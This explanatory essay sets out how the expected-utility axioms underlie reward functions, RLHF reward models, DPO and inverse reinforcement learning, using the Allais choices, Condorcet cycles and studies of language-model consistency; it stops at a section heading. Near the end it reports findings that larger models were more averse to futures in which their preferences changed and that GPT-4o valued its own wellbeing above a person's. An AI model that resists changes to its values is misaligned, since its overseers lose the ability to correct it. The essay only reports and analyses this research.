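# Specifying AI objectives when preferences violate the expected-utility axioms

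## What do the expected-utility axioms say, and why do AI objectives depend on them?

Expected utility theory is an account of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave it its modern form in the 1940s, and AI researchers later adopted it. Most methods for giving an AI system an objective produce a single number, which the system tries to maximize on average. Such a number can represent a person's preferences only if those preferences meet four consistency conditions, called the expected-utility axioms. People often violate these axioms, sometimes apparently by mistake and sometimes in ways that seem reasonable, or at least have able defenders. A designer who wants an AI system to serve people with such preferences has to decide what the number should measure, or whether to use one at all.

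### Outcomes, lotteries and utility

An *outcome* is a description of what results from a choice, at whatever level of detail the person describing it picks. A *lottery* is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. For example, taking a train that may run late is a lottery over arriving on time and arriving late, and a sure thing is a lottery that gives one outcome probability 1. Two lotteries can also be mixed to form a third. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) works through an example in which a lottery p gives three outcomes the probabilities 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and a lottery q gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Playing p with probability 0.6 and q with probability 0.4 gives the outcomes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. This mixture is usually written αp + (1 − α)q, here with α = 0.6.

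Preferences compare lotteries. Writing p ≿ q means that a person finds p at least as good as q; p ≻ q means that she finds it strictly better, and p ~ q that she finds the two equally good. A *utility function* u puts a number on each outcome in such a way that preferred lotteries have higher expected numbers. The expected utility of p is the sum, over all outcomes o, of probability times utility:

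EU(p) = Σ p(o) u(o)

A ranking of outcomes does not settle what to do under uncertainty, because the sizes of the utility gaps between them also matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of someone setting out on a long walk, with a 60% chance of rain, who can take an umbrella or leave it at home. Suppose staying dry with her hands free has utility 10, staying dry but carrying an umbrella 5, and getting wet 0. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the outcomes keep their order, but leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 4.4 and taking it 4, so she should leave it. It is not obvious what could justify one set of gaps over another.

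### The four axioms and the theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's answer was to get the gaps out of the person's preferences between lotteries, provided those preferences meet certain conditions. Textbooks differ a little in how they state the conditions. In roughly the compact form that Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, use, they are:

- *Completeness*: the person can compare any two lotteries. For all p and q, p ≿ q or q ≿ p.
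- *Transitivity*: if she finds p at least as good as q, and q at least as good as r, she finds p at least as good as r. For all p, q and r, if p ≿ q and q ≿ r, then p ≿ r.
- *Independence*: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves her preference between them unchanged. For all p, q and r, and every α with 0 < α ≤ 1, p ≿ q if and only if αp + (1 − α)r ≿ αq + (1 − α)r.
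- *Continuity*: if q lies between p and r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q. If p ≿ q ≿ r, there is an α between 0 and 1 such that αp + (1 − α)r ~ q.

A coin toss can illustrate independence. Suppose a person prefers p to q and must pick one of them before a coin toss that will give her either her pick or r. Her pick matters only if the coin doesn't give her r, and in that case she prefers p. So the possibility of getting r seems to give her no reason to switch to q.

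Continuity seems false to many people because they would refuse any gamble between winning £10 and losing their lives. But as Stefánsson points out in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, the same people would presumably cross the street to pick up a £10 note, even though crossing carries a small risk of death. The economist Robert Aumann, whom Stefánsson quotes, thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable axiom, even as an ideal, because it requires a definite preference between lotteries that nobody will ever face. Few people dispute transitivity, partly because an agent with cyclic preferences seems open to a money pump, a series of trades that the agent finds individually acceptable but that leaves it with less than it could have kept for free.

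Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for all lotteries p and q,

p ≿ q exactly when Σ p(o) u(o) ≥ Σ q(o) u(o).

Li has since checked the proof in the proof assistant Lean 4. Because the theorem holds in both directions, anyone who writes down a utility function for a person and has a machine maximise its expected value has assumed, knowingly or not, that the person's preferences satisfy all four axioms.

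The theorem also provides a way to measure utility. Stefánsson's example is someone who prefers apples to bananas and bananas to citrus fruit. We can set u(apple) = 1 and u(citrus) = 0. Continuity guarantees that there is a lottery between apples and citrus fruit that she finds exactly as good as a banana for certain. If that lottery gives her the apple with probability 0.75, then u(banana) = 0.75.

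The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary. Any function u′ = au + b with a > 0 represents the same preferences as u, and no other function does. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. Whichever of these functions we use, the step from citrus fruit to bananas is three times the step from bananas to apples. But it is meaningless to say that apples are a third better than bananas, or that one person's banana is worth more than another person's. This lack of a common scale between people causes trouble as soon as a system pools their judgements. The numbers only summarise what a person prefers and don't have to correspond to anything in her head.

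### A cycle and the Allais choices

Suppose someone comparing three flats prefers X to Y because X is larger, Y to Z because Y is cheaper, and Z to X because Z is closer to work. These preferences are cyclic, so they violate transitivity. A utility function representing them would need u(X) > u(Y) and u(Y) > u(Z), which imply u(X) > u(Z), but it would also need u(Z) > u(X). This proof doesn't use probabilities, so it rules out not just expected utility but any way of scoring the flats that agrees with all three preferences.

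The French economist Maurice Allais published a subtler violation in 1953. It involves two separate choices, one between lotteries A and B and one between lotteries C and D. Each lottery is a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| B | nothing | $5m | $1m |
| C | $1m | $1m | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5m | nothing |

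A is a certain $1m, and B offers a 10% chance of $5m, an 89% chance of $1m and a 1% chance of nothing. C offers an 11% chance of $1m and otherwise nothing, while D offers a 10% chance of $5m and otherwise nothing. Many people prefer A to B and D to C. When they could have $1m for certain, a chance of $5m does not seem worth even a 1% risk of getting nothing. Between C and D, the most likely result is nothing either way, so giving up one percentage point of probability for a prize five times as large looks like a good exchange.

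Together the two preferences contradict independence. Write M for a sure $1m, N for a sure nothing, and R for a draw from tickets 2–11 and ticket 1 alone under B or D, which gives a 10/11 chance of $5m and a 1/11 chance of nothing. Then:

A = 0.11 M + 0.89 M

B = 0.11 R + 0.89 M

C = 0.11 M + 0.89 N

D = 0.11 R + 0.89 N

A and B share 0.89 M, so by independence A ≻ B holds exactly when M ≻ R. C and D share 0.89 N, so C ≻ D also holds exactly when M ≻ R. Anyone who prefers A to B must therefore prefer C to D. Preferring A to B and D to C also leads to a contradiction in the utilities, because A ≻ B requires 0.11 u($1m) to be greater than 0.10 u($5m) + 0.01 u(nothing), and D ≻ C requires it to be less.

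A person with these preferences can still rank the four lotteries without a cycle, for instance A, B, D, C from best to worst, and four scores can record that ranking. But no set of scores for the three prizes, averaged by probability within each lottery, can reproduce it. This matters for AI because some stages of training only score options, while others average the scores.

### Where AI systems assume the axioms

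The oldest practice is to write the score by hand. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error which actions score highly, the designer supplies a reward function that returns a number at each step. The field works on the assumption, called the reward hypothesis, that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of these numbers. Summing step by step further limits what a designer can ask for. Shakerinava and colleagues treat reward as utility and consider a designer who thinks some accident is so bad that no gain elsewhere justifies any added probability of it. Her preference violates continuity. If p and q are safe outcomes and p is better, continuity requires some mixture of p and the accident to be exactly as good as q. For her, every mixture with any chance of the accident is worse than q, and p with no chance of it is better. No finite penalty for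 the accident can express this preference, because a small enough risk would still be worth taking.

Nobody can write down what makes a good answer to an arbitrary question, so developers of language models learn a score for answers from comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the standard pipeline in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a model to imitate good answers written by people. They then show judges pairs of responses to the same prompt, record which response each judge prefers, and use these preferences to train a reward model, a network that predicts a single score r(x, y) for a response y to a prompt x. Finally, they adjust the policy, the rule the language model uses to pick responses, so that its responses score highly.

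The link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley–Terry formula. It gives the probability that a judge prefers response y₁ to response y₂ as

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Only the difference between the scores matters. A difference of zero means even odds, and a difference of log 2, about 0.69, means that the judge picks y₁ two times out of three. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the formula from a picture of a judge who perceives each response's reward with some random error and picks whichever looks larger. Underneath the error they assume preferences that are complete and transitive. To fit the reward model, developers look for the r that makes the recorded choices most probable, which means maximising the average of log σ(r(x,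 y_w) − r(x, y_l)), with y_w the response that the judge preferred and y_l the one she rejected. In the last stage they choose the policy π to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the second term is a penalty, of strength τ, for drifting away from the model they started with. The penalty makes it harder for the policy to exploit errors in the reward model.

Taking the expectation in that last formula assumes independence and continuity. The comparisons give no evidence for either, because the judges compared finished responses, not gambles between them. A gap in Bradley–Terry scores measures how reliably people pick one response over another, not how much better they think it is. For example, nearly everyone prefers a reply without a spelling mistake to the same reply with one, so the gap is large, though few people care very much. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut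 that trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, also assumes transitivity. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) explain in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that it rewrites the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities and puts the result into the same Bradley–Terry formula.

An assistant can also try to work out what a person wants by watching what she does. Inverse reinforcement learning takes a record of behaviour and searches for the reward function that would make sense of it. People make mistakes, so researchers usually build in some noise. In the most common model, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe and criticise, the probability that she makes choice c is

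P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)]).

When β is zero she chooses at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always choosing what is best for her. The formula uses expected utility, so in the Allais choices A's advantage over B equals C's advantage over D, whatever utilities the assistant tries. The model therefore has to give the choice of A over B the same probability as the choice of C over D. Suppose the assistant observes someone who always takes A over B and D over C, and who faces the two choices equally often. The best fit sets both probabilities at one half, so the assistant models a person with two firm preferences as choosing at random.

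### What a cycle does to training

Cyclic preferences have a similar effect on a reward model, and they can arise even when every judge is consistent. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives the classic example, the Condorcet paradox. A third of the judges rank three responses y₁, y₂, y₃ from best to worst, a third rank them y₂, y₃, y₁, and a third rank them y₃, y₁, y₂. Two-thirds then prefer y₁ to y₂, two-thirds prefer y₂ to y₃, and two-thirds prefer y₃ to y₁.

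Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show that no rewards fit these figures. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, each two-thirds majority implies a reward difference of log 2, so the three differences around the cycle should add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08. But their sum, (r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + (r₃ − r₁), is zero for any rewards.

Fitting still produces rewards, but they depend on how often the judges compare each pair, which has nothing to do with what anyone prefers. If the judges compare each pair equally often, the best fit gives all three responses the same reward, and the policy learns nothing from the comparisons even though two-thirds of the judges agreed on each one. If they compare y₁ with y₂ far more often than the other pairs, the rewards are about 0.69 for y₁, 0.35 for y₃ and 0 for y₂. Training then pushes the policy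 towards y₁, even though two-thirds of the judges prefer y₃ to y₁. If they compared y₂ with y₃ most often instead, y₂ would get the highest reward.

Neither more data nor a better formula would help. Optimising a policy against a reward moves it towards the highest-scoring response, but here every response loses to some other response by two to one, so there is no best response. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that, if no pair ties exactly, a reward function that agrees with the majority on every pair exists if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. Agreement here means only that the preferred response gets the higher score, which is a much weaker requirement than Bradley–Terry's. Some cycles do less harm than others. In another of their examples, a fourth response beats each of three cycling responses with between 51% and 53% of the vote. That response is a Condorcet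 winner, an option that beats every other in pairwise comparison, and a policy could sensibly settle on it even though no reward function agrees with the majority on every pair.

It is harder to say how common cycles are. Liu and colleagues sampled possible ways of dividing judges among the six rankings of three responses, and about 6% produced a cycle. They also prove that if each judge draws a ranking at random, the chance of at least one cycle approaches certainty as the number of responses grows, even when the draw favours some responses to a limited degree. The proof shows that cycles can arise without irrationality or an unusual set of judges. It does not show how often they occur in real datasets, because real judges do not rank at random and often agree for shared reasons.

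A designer who finds that preferences violate an axiom can respond in four ways. She can correct the preferences, if she thinks the person made a mistake and would take back one of the choices. She can redescribe the outcomes, adding attributes such as regret at having turned down a sure million, so that one outcome becomes several and the preferences over them satisfy the axiom. She can train on the preferences as they are, using a method that learns from pairwise comparisons without converting them into a score for each response. Or she can give the AI an objective that doesn't require the axiom. Shakerinava and colleagues, for example, drop continuity and compare lotteries by a list of utilities in order of priority.

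## Are violations of the axioms mistakes that should be corrected?

When Allais put his choices to the American statistician Leonard Savage, Savage gave the common answers, A over B and D over C. He later laid the lotteries out as a hundred numbered tickets, saw that tickets 12 to 100 gave the same result for both lotteries in each pair, and switched from D to C. "In reversing my preference … I have corrected an error," he wrote (quoted in Nielsen and Rehbeck, *When Choices Are Mistakes*, 2022). If most violations are like Savage's, a designer can correct the preferences first and then give the AI an ordinary utility function. The evidence supports this approach for some violations. But a set of preferences can usually be made consistent in more than one way, and the axioms don't determine which way the person would want.

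### How often do people choose in cycles?

The best-known evidence that individuals have cyclic preferences comes from *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), in which the psychologist Amos Tversky offered people choices among five gambles. These ran from a 7/24 chance of winning $5 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4. From each gamble to the next, the prize fell by 25 cents and the chance of winning rose by 1/24. A difference of 1/24 is easy to ignore, so someone comparing neighbouring gambles may choose the larger prize. The chances of winning the first and last gambles differ too much to ignore, so between those two she may choose the better chance. She would then prefer each gamble to the next one and the last to the first, which is a cycle.

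Eight of the 18 students who volunteered chose between the gambles in each of the ten pairs 20 times, with other questions in between to keep them from repeating answers from memory. People often answer differently when given the same choice repeatedly, so Tversky counted a student as preferring one gamble to another if she picked it more than half the time. By that count, some of the students had cyclic preferences.

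Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue against using majority choices to test whether a person's preferences are transitive. They imagine a student who meets his adviser three times a week and lets her choose between two places each time. Over the term she picks the alumni centre over the library two times in three, the library over the coffee shop two times in three, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre two times in three. Her choices form this cycle because she teaches in a different building each day and always picks whichever place is nearer. Her ranking is transitive each day, and the cycle appears only when the student adds the days together, just as a majority of judges can have cyclic preferences when no single judge does.

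Regenwetter and colleagues therefore test a weaker hypothesis, that a person has some transitive ranking each time she chooses, though not always the same one. Whenever she ranks x above y and y above z, she must also rank x above z, so the probabilities of her choices have to satisfy

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1.

For the adviser, the sum is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, so she just passes. Someone who picks x over y 90% of the time, y over z 90% of the time and x over z 70% of the time fails with 1.1, even though their majority choices contain no cycle. When Regenwetter and colleagues applied the test to 107 sets of choices pooled across participants, 12 exceeded the limit, but only four did so by a statistically significant margin, and chance alone could account for about five at the usual 5% threshold. They also note that a 1985 reanalysis had found only one of Tversky's own violations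 to be significant. In the 20 years before their paper, over 600 works had cited Tversky's paper and fewer than 25 had cited the reanalysis.

Passing this test is weaker evidence when the data are pooled, because pooled data can pass even if every participant has cyclic preferences. If half the participants have one cycle and the other half have the reverse cycle, every pair splits evenly. Some lotteries also seem to produce real cycles. Suppose lottery A pays $2, $4 or $9 with equal chances, B pays $1, $6 or $8, and C pays $3, $5 or $7. All three pay $5 on average, but A has a 5/9 chance of paying more than B, B has a 5/9 chance of paying more than C, and C has a 5/9 chance of paying more than A. A person who always takes the lottery that is likelier to pay more will therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*,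 designed lotteries with this property and report that cycles can be the most common pattern of preference, even after they allow for noisy but transitive choosers.

So people probably choose in cycles less often than the literature after Tversky suggested, though an experimenter who picks the options carefully can make them do so. The adviser's example also shows that not all variation in choices is noise. Her choices depend on where she is teaching, and she never makes an error. An assistant would do better to find out where she is teaching than to average her choices into one fixed ranking, which would send her to the wrong building on most days.

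### What people do when they see the conflict

How often people violate independence also depends heavily on which lotteries they face. Nielsen and Rehbeck wanted to see what people would do about their violations, so they took their questions from earlier papers that had found violations. Their main experiment had three stages and 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University.

In the first stage, subjects saw general rules for choosing, drawn as diagrams in which coloured circles stood for unknown lotteries. For each rule, they decided whether to let it determine their choice or to choose for themselves. If a subject had picked a rule and the experimenters later drew it for payment, the rule determined her lottery and she received whatever that lottery paid. In the second stage, subjects made 33 choices between actual lotteries. In the third, they saw each conflict between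 their choices and a rule they had picked, displayed side by side. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

| Rule | What it requires | Picked the rule | Of those, broke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Take the lottery with the better chance of exceeding any given prize | 90% | 85% |
| Consistency | Choose the same way when the same pair comes up again | 85% | 46% |
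| Transitivity | If you choose p over q and q over r, choose p over r | 83% | 43% |
| Independence | Keep your preference when both lotteries are mixed with a third | 83% | 75% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | If you choose p from three options, choose it from two of them | 83% | 38% |
| Branch independence | Keep your preference when the part two lotteries share changes | 82% | 24% |

The Allais choices break branch independence, because the two pairs differ only in the part common to both lotteries in each pair. The last column does not show which rules are hardest to follow, since the number and difficulty of the questions varied by rule. Nearly half of those who wanted to be consistent answered the same question in two different ways, so some of the other violations must also be slips. Wanting a rule did not help subjects follow it. Those who had picked a rule broke it in 30% of cases and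 the others in 24%, a difference that could be chance.

When subjects saw that their lottery choices conflicted with the rule, they changed the choices to fit it in 47% of cases, dropped the rule in 13%, and left the conflict unresolved in 37%. When they resolved it in one of the first two ways, they kept the rule nearly four times in five.

Subjects may just have gone along with what the experimenters seemed to want. To check for this, Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the opposite of each rule, for instance that someone who chooses p over q and q over r should choose r over p. Only about 11% of subjects picked these, and those who did were much more likely to drop them when they saw a conflict. This rules out blind obedience to whatever appears on the screen, but subjects may still have deferred to rules that look like logic. In a shorter online version, people who did worse on a test of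 careful thinking were more likely to revise towards independence. They may have made more mistakes initially, or they may have deferred more readily. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) says that both this design and its main rival, in which the experimenter directly confronts people with their violations, involve some sort of "education" or "preaching".

The diagrams may also have made the rules more appealing, because independence is easier to accept for coloured circles than for a choice that includes a guaranteed million. Someone who accepts a general principle and then meets a case where she wants to break it has learned something about the principle as well as about herself, and it isn't obvious that she should follow the principle.

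People can also revise their Allais choices in either of two ways to satisfy independence. Savage kept A and moved from D to C, but someone else could keep D and move from A to B. Savage's utilities would then favour the safer lottery in each pair, while the other person's would favour the riskier one. An AI that corrects someone's Allais choices has to guess which revision she would make, and its guess will affect every risky decision it later makes for her.

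### How consistent are language models?

Language models now supply many of the comparisons that developers use for training, so the models' consistency matters too. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) includes a test for each of the four expected-utility axioms.

- *Completeness.* The model chooses between two options, such as $100 today and $105 tomorrow, and then sees the same pair in the other order. It fails if it calls the options incomparable or if its answer depends on the order.
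- *Transitivity.* The model compares three options in pairs. In one set, the options are to tell a lie that saves a life, to stay silent while someone dies, and to tell a truth that leads to a death.
- *Continuity.* The model chooses between $20 for sure and a gamble on $30 or $10, while the chance of $30 rises from 0 to 100% in steps of five points. It should switch from the sure $20 to the gamble once and not switch back.
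- *Independence.* The model compares two lotteries, and then compares them again after the experimenters have mixed each with the same third lottery.

Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering complied with the axioms more often than models that answered at once, across model families and sizes. It is less clear what this improvement means. In the continuity and independence tests, the model was instructed to maximise its monetary gain. A model that does this and multiplies correctly will pass both tests whatever its preferences, or even if it has none, so the improvement on those tests may reflect better arithmetic. The completeness and transitivity tests often did not specify a goal, but when Tak and colleagues asked the small model Qwen3-8B to choose between $20 and $30, it spent most of its reasoning on whether an AI that cannot receive money should answer "Indifferent" before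 choosing the $30.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had already reached a more striking conclusion, that large models have coherent values of their own. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had 23 models choose between pairs of them, in both orders. They then checked random triples for cycles. Random choices would have made a quarter of the triples cyclic. The share fell steadily as models became more capable, and was below 1% in the largest. The value that more capable models put on a lottery was also closer to the average value of its outcomes, as expected utility requires.

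Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this conclusion with a more demanding method. They took 100 of the same descriptions and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, varying one feature at a time. They then had models compare each version with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. If a model prefers some outcome to an alternative, it should also prefer an improved version of that outcome, so its chance of picking the outcome should never fall as the versions get better. If it falls, the model may prefer A to B, an improved A to A, and yet B to the improved A, which is a cycle. On average, only 59.5% of the sequences rose without a dip. The models could rank the versions themselves, picking the better one about 97% of the time in direct comparisons.

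Larger models did not consistently do better. With reasoning switched off, the smallest of three GPT-5.4 models scored 25.3%, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. Reasoning raised these scores to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%, but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5% to 70.7%. One small dip anywhere in the seven versions counts as a failure, even though most curves rose overall. But a model that picks the outcome every time, however bad the version, passes. This may have helped Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest score but unusually flat curves.

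The two results can be reconciled. A random triple, such as a parrot, a new law and a natural disaster, rarely contains outcomes close in value, so it seldom tests how well a model ranks close outcomes. Comparisons between neighbouring versions of one outcome mainly test this. The models seem to have a rough ranking that is reliable for large differences in value and unreliable for small ones. Training comparisons often involve small differences, since both responses usually come from the same model. Some of the cycles that models produce are also too regular to be noise around a single ranking.

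Other failures depend on how the experimenter presents the options. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments with different average returns and risks. The choices were almost perfectly transitive and continuous. But moving an option to another place in the list could change the value a model attached to it, and adding a third investment that was worse in every respect could change how strongly the model preferred one of the original two. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders before they fitted their utilities, which removes the effect of position from the results but not from the models.

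### How a designer can correct preferences

The simplest correction is to find the consistent scores that come closest to the data and treat whatever is left over as noise. Mazeika and colleagues do this with a model named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Each outcome o has a utility that varies from moment to moment around a mean μ(o) with variance σ²(o), and the chance of preferring x to y is

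P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. The designer searches for the means and variances that best match the recorded choices and keeps the means as the corrected utilities. Unlike the Bradley–Terry formula, this lets some outcomes be harder to judge than others. But x beats y more than half the time only if its mean is higher, so the fitted majorities can never form a cycle.

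The person comparing three flats likes X for its size, Y for its price and Z for its distance from work. Suppose she picks X over Y 80% of the time, Y over Z 80% of the time and Z over X 60% of the time. If she makes each comparison equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.27 for X, 0 for Y and −0.27 for Z. These scores imply that she prefers X to Z 63% of the time, but she actually picks Z over X 60% of the time. The fit corrects her choices of Z over X if they were mistakes, but misrepresents her preferences if the walk to work really does decide that comparison for her. The scores and the flat the assistant recommends are the same in both cases.

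A designer can also ask questions in a way that rules out cycles. When a subject chooses p over q and q over r, Nielsen and Rehbeck's transitivity rule fills in p over r without a further question. Asking for a complete ranking or a score out of ten has the same effect. Regenwetter and colleagues point out that forced choices between two options similarly impose completeness, because subjects cannot answer that they have no preference.

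The resulting data are consistent, but they can depend on the order of the questions. If the assistant asks the flat-hunter about X and Y and then about Y and Z, it infers that she prefers X to Z and ranks X first. If it asks about Y and Z and then about Z and X, it infers that she prefers Y to X and ranks Y first. If it asks about Z and X and then about X and Y, it ranks Z first. Whoever writes the questionnaire therefore determines which flat ranks first, and no one could tell this from the answers.

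Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed building the utility function from smaller pieces. In the Future of Life Institute's interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he starts from a result he had helped to prove, that nobody can infer an agent's preferences from its behaviour alone. The same behaviour could come from someone who wants a thing and pursues it well, or from someone who wants the opposite and pursues it badly, so an observer has to assume something about how rational the person is.

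Armstrong assumes that preferences lie in the small mental models people use when they think about a situation. Someone going to the cinema, for example, pictures herself watching the film with and without a friend, and labels one picture as better. Armstrong calls this a partial preference because it leaves out almost everything else in the world. The AI would identify many of these partial preferences and then combine them by default rules. It would add up preferences about the world, such as wanting the economy to grow. Armstrong thinks preferences about the person's own identity are more fragile, so the AI would combine those more cautiously, so that none of them loses too much. The person's views about her own preferences could override the defaults, within limits that ensure the process always produces an answer.

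He wants the result to be a utility function mainly for stability. Inconsistent preferences tend to change as people notice and fix the inconsistencies, and people can lose things they value along the way. He doesn't want the AI to refine the preferences until they are perfectly harmonious, because very simple preferences are the easiest to harmonise and much of what people care about would disappear.

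The proposal makes the designer's choices explicit, which is an advantage over fitting scores and treating whatever doesn't fit as noise, but it doesn't make those choices easier. To add up the flat-hunter's preferences about size, price and distance, the AI needs to know how many minutes' walk a spare room is worth to her. Her choices between pairs of flats don't determine that number, so the default rules will set it.

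### Training for consistency without labels

Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes correcting the model itself during training. The method is to generate artificial choice problems, record the model's answers, measure how inconsistent they are, and add that measure to the training loss as a penalty, so nobody has to say which answers are right. Andrews describes separate penalties for beliefs, choices under a budget, and investments whose returns depend on uncertain events.

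For beliefs, the penalty is the profit that a gambler could guarantee by betting against the model's stated probabilities. If a model gives a 60% chance of rain and a 50% chance of no rain, the gambler sells it a bet on each at those odds. With a total stake of $1, she makes five cents whether or not it rains, so the penalty is 0.05. The penalty is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent.

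For choices under a budget, Andrews uses the critical cost efficiency index, which the economist Sydney Afriat devised in 1973. Suppose a model does someone's shopping with $20 a week and buys only apples and bread rolls.

| | Apple | Roll | Basket bought | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $2 | $1 | 8 apples, 4 rolls | $19 |
| Week 2 | $1 | $2 | 6 apples, 7 rolls | $16 |

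In week 1 the model could have bought the second basket and had $1 left over, so its choice reveals a preference for the first. In week 2 it could have bought the first basket and had $4 left over, so its choice reveals the opposite preference. No utility function that always ranks more food higher can explain both choices. Afriat proved that some utility function of this kind explains a finite set of such choices if and only if no chain of revealed preferences leads back to a basket that would have been strictly cheaper than the one the model bought.

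The index measures how serious the violation is. For a given number e between 0 and 1, the other basket counts as affordable only if it costs at most e times what the model spent. With e = 1, both comparisons count and they conflict. Once e falls below 19/20 = 0.95, the second basket no longer counts as affordable in week 1, so the week 1 choice reveals nothing about it and the conflict disappears. The other comparison counts until e falls below 16/20 = 0.8, but removing one of the two is enough. The index is therefore 0.95, and the penalty, one minus the index, is 0.05.

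Two different changes would bring the penalty to zero. The model could buy 8 apples and 6 rolls in week 2, which suits someone who likes apples. Or it could buy 4 apples and 12 rolls in week 1, which suits someone who mostly wants whatever is cheap. The penalty gives no reason to prefer either. It is also zero if the model spends the whole budget on apples every week, even if the family doesn't like them.

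Andrews describes technical flaws in the index. It can equal 1 even when the choices conflict, if some basket costs exactly as much as the model spent. Drawing prices at random from a continuous range makes such ties extremely unlikely. Tests with only two goods may also be too easy. GPT-3.5, an early model, averaged above 0.997 on one, so a penalty would have had almost nothing to correct. Andrews suggests using more goods, many more budgets, and several wordings of the same problem, so that a model scores lower if its answer changes when only the wording does. He also recommends giving the model a fixed role within each set of questions, because a grocery shopper and a pension manager need not have the same tastes.

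The penalty for investments can enforce independence, but the budget penalty can't because it doesn't involve risk. The investment penalty is zero only if every choice can be explained by one set of beliefs and one utility function for money, in which extra money never matters more as you get richer. A designer who uses this penalty has decided that the model should be an expected-utility maximiser. As Andrews acknowledges, that excludes attitudes some people find reasonable, such as preferring known risks to unknown ones.

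### When is correction justified?

Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, argue for building AI on explicit axioms rather than observed behaviour, because people are good at stating rational principles but bad at acting on them. Nielsen and Rehbeck's results fit that description closely. But the axioms only constrain preferences and don't supply them. If the preferences come from observed behaviour, the problem of interpreting that behaviour returns.

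The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden raised a deeper objection in 2016. They criticised a common method in behavioural economics, which treats a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell that causes errors. The economist tries to remove the errors and recover what the inner agent wants. They think there is no good evidence for such an agent. If the flat-hunter's attention moves from size to price to distance depending on which flats are in front of her, removing the effect of attention might leave no preference at all, let alone a consistent one. Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects left 37% of conflicts unresolved, which is what one would expect on this view, though tired or uninterested subjects might have done the same. Armstrong concedes part of the point. He thinks contradictory preferences are relatively easy to deal with, and that the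 hard cases are situations a person has never considered, where she has no preference for the AI to find.

Making an AI consistent would not make it safe, either. The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also more averse to futures in which their preferences had changed. As Andrews stresses, a model can satisfy every axiom and still have a terrible objective. Such a model may even be more dangerous than an inconsistent one with the same leanings, because it will pursue its objective more reliably.

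Some corrections are still easy to defend. A person who picks a lottery that is worse in every respect does worse by her own standards, whatever they are. If a model's answer changes with the order of the options, averaging over both orders overrides nothing that anyone cares about. Correcting the Allais choices is harder to defend, because someone who studies the table of tickets and still prefers A to B and D to C may have a reason that the table leaves out. The table lists ticket 1 as paying nothing under both B and D, but if she draws it under B, she has turned down a certain million, while under D she has turned down a million that she probably wouldn't have won.

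## How does adding attributes to outcomes make preferences consistent?

In the Allais choices, a utility function for sums of money has to give ticket 1 the same number under B as under D. Someone who cares about the difference between the two cases will then look inconsistent, even if the only fault is that the outcomes are described too briefly. To redescribe the outcomes, the designer takes a set of choices that violates an axiom, finds an outcome that appears in more than one of them, and identifies what differs between its appearances. She adds this difference to the description, which splits the outcome into two, and checks the axioms again.

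The added attribute has to differ between comparisons that involve the same option. Describing the three flats by size, price and distance from work would not make the flat-hunter's preferences consistent, because these attributes of X are the same whether she compares it with Y or with Z. She would need an attribute such as having turned down a flat near work, which applies to choosing X in one comparison but not in the other.

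### Maurice's holiday

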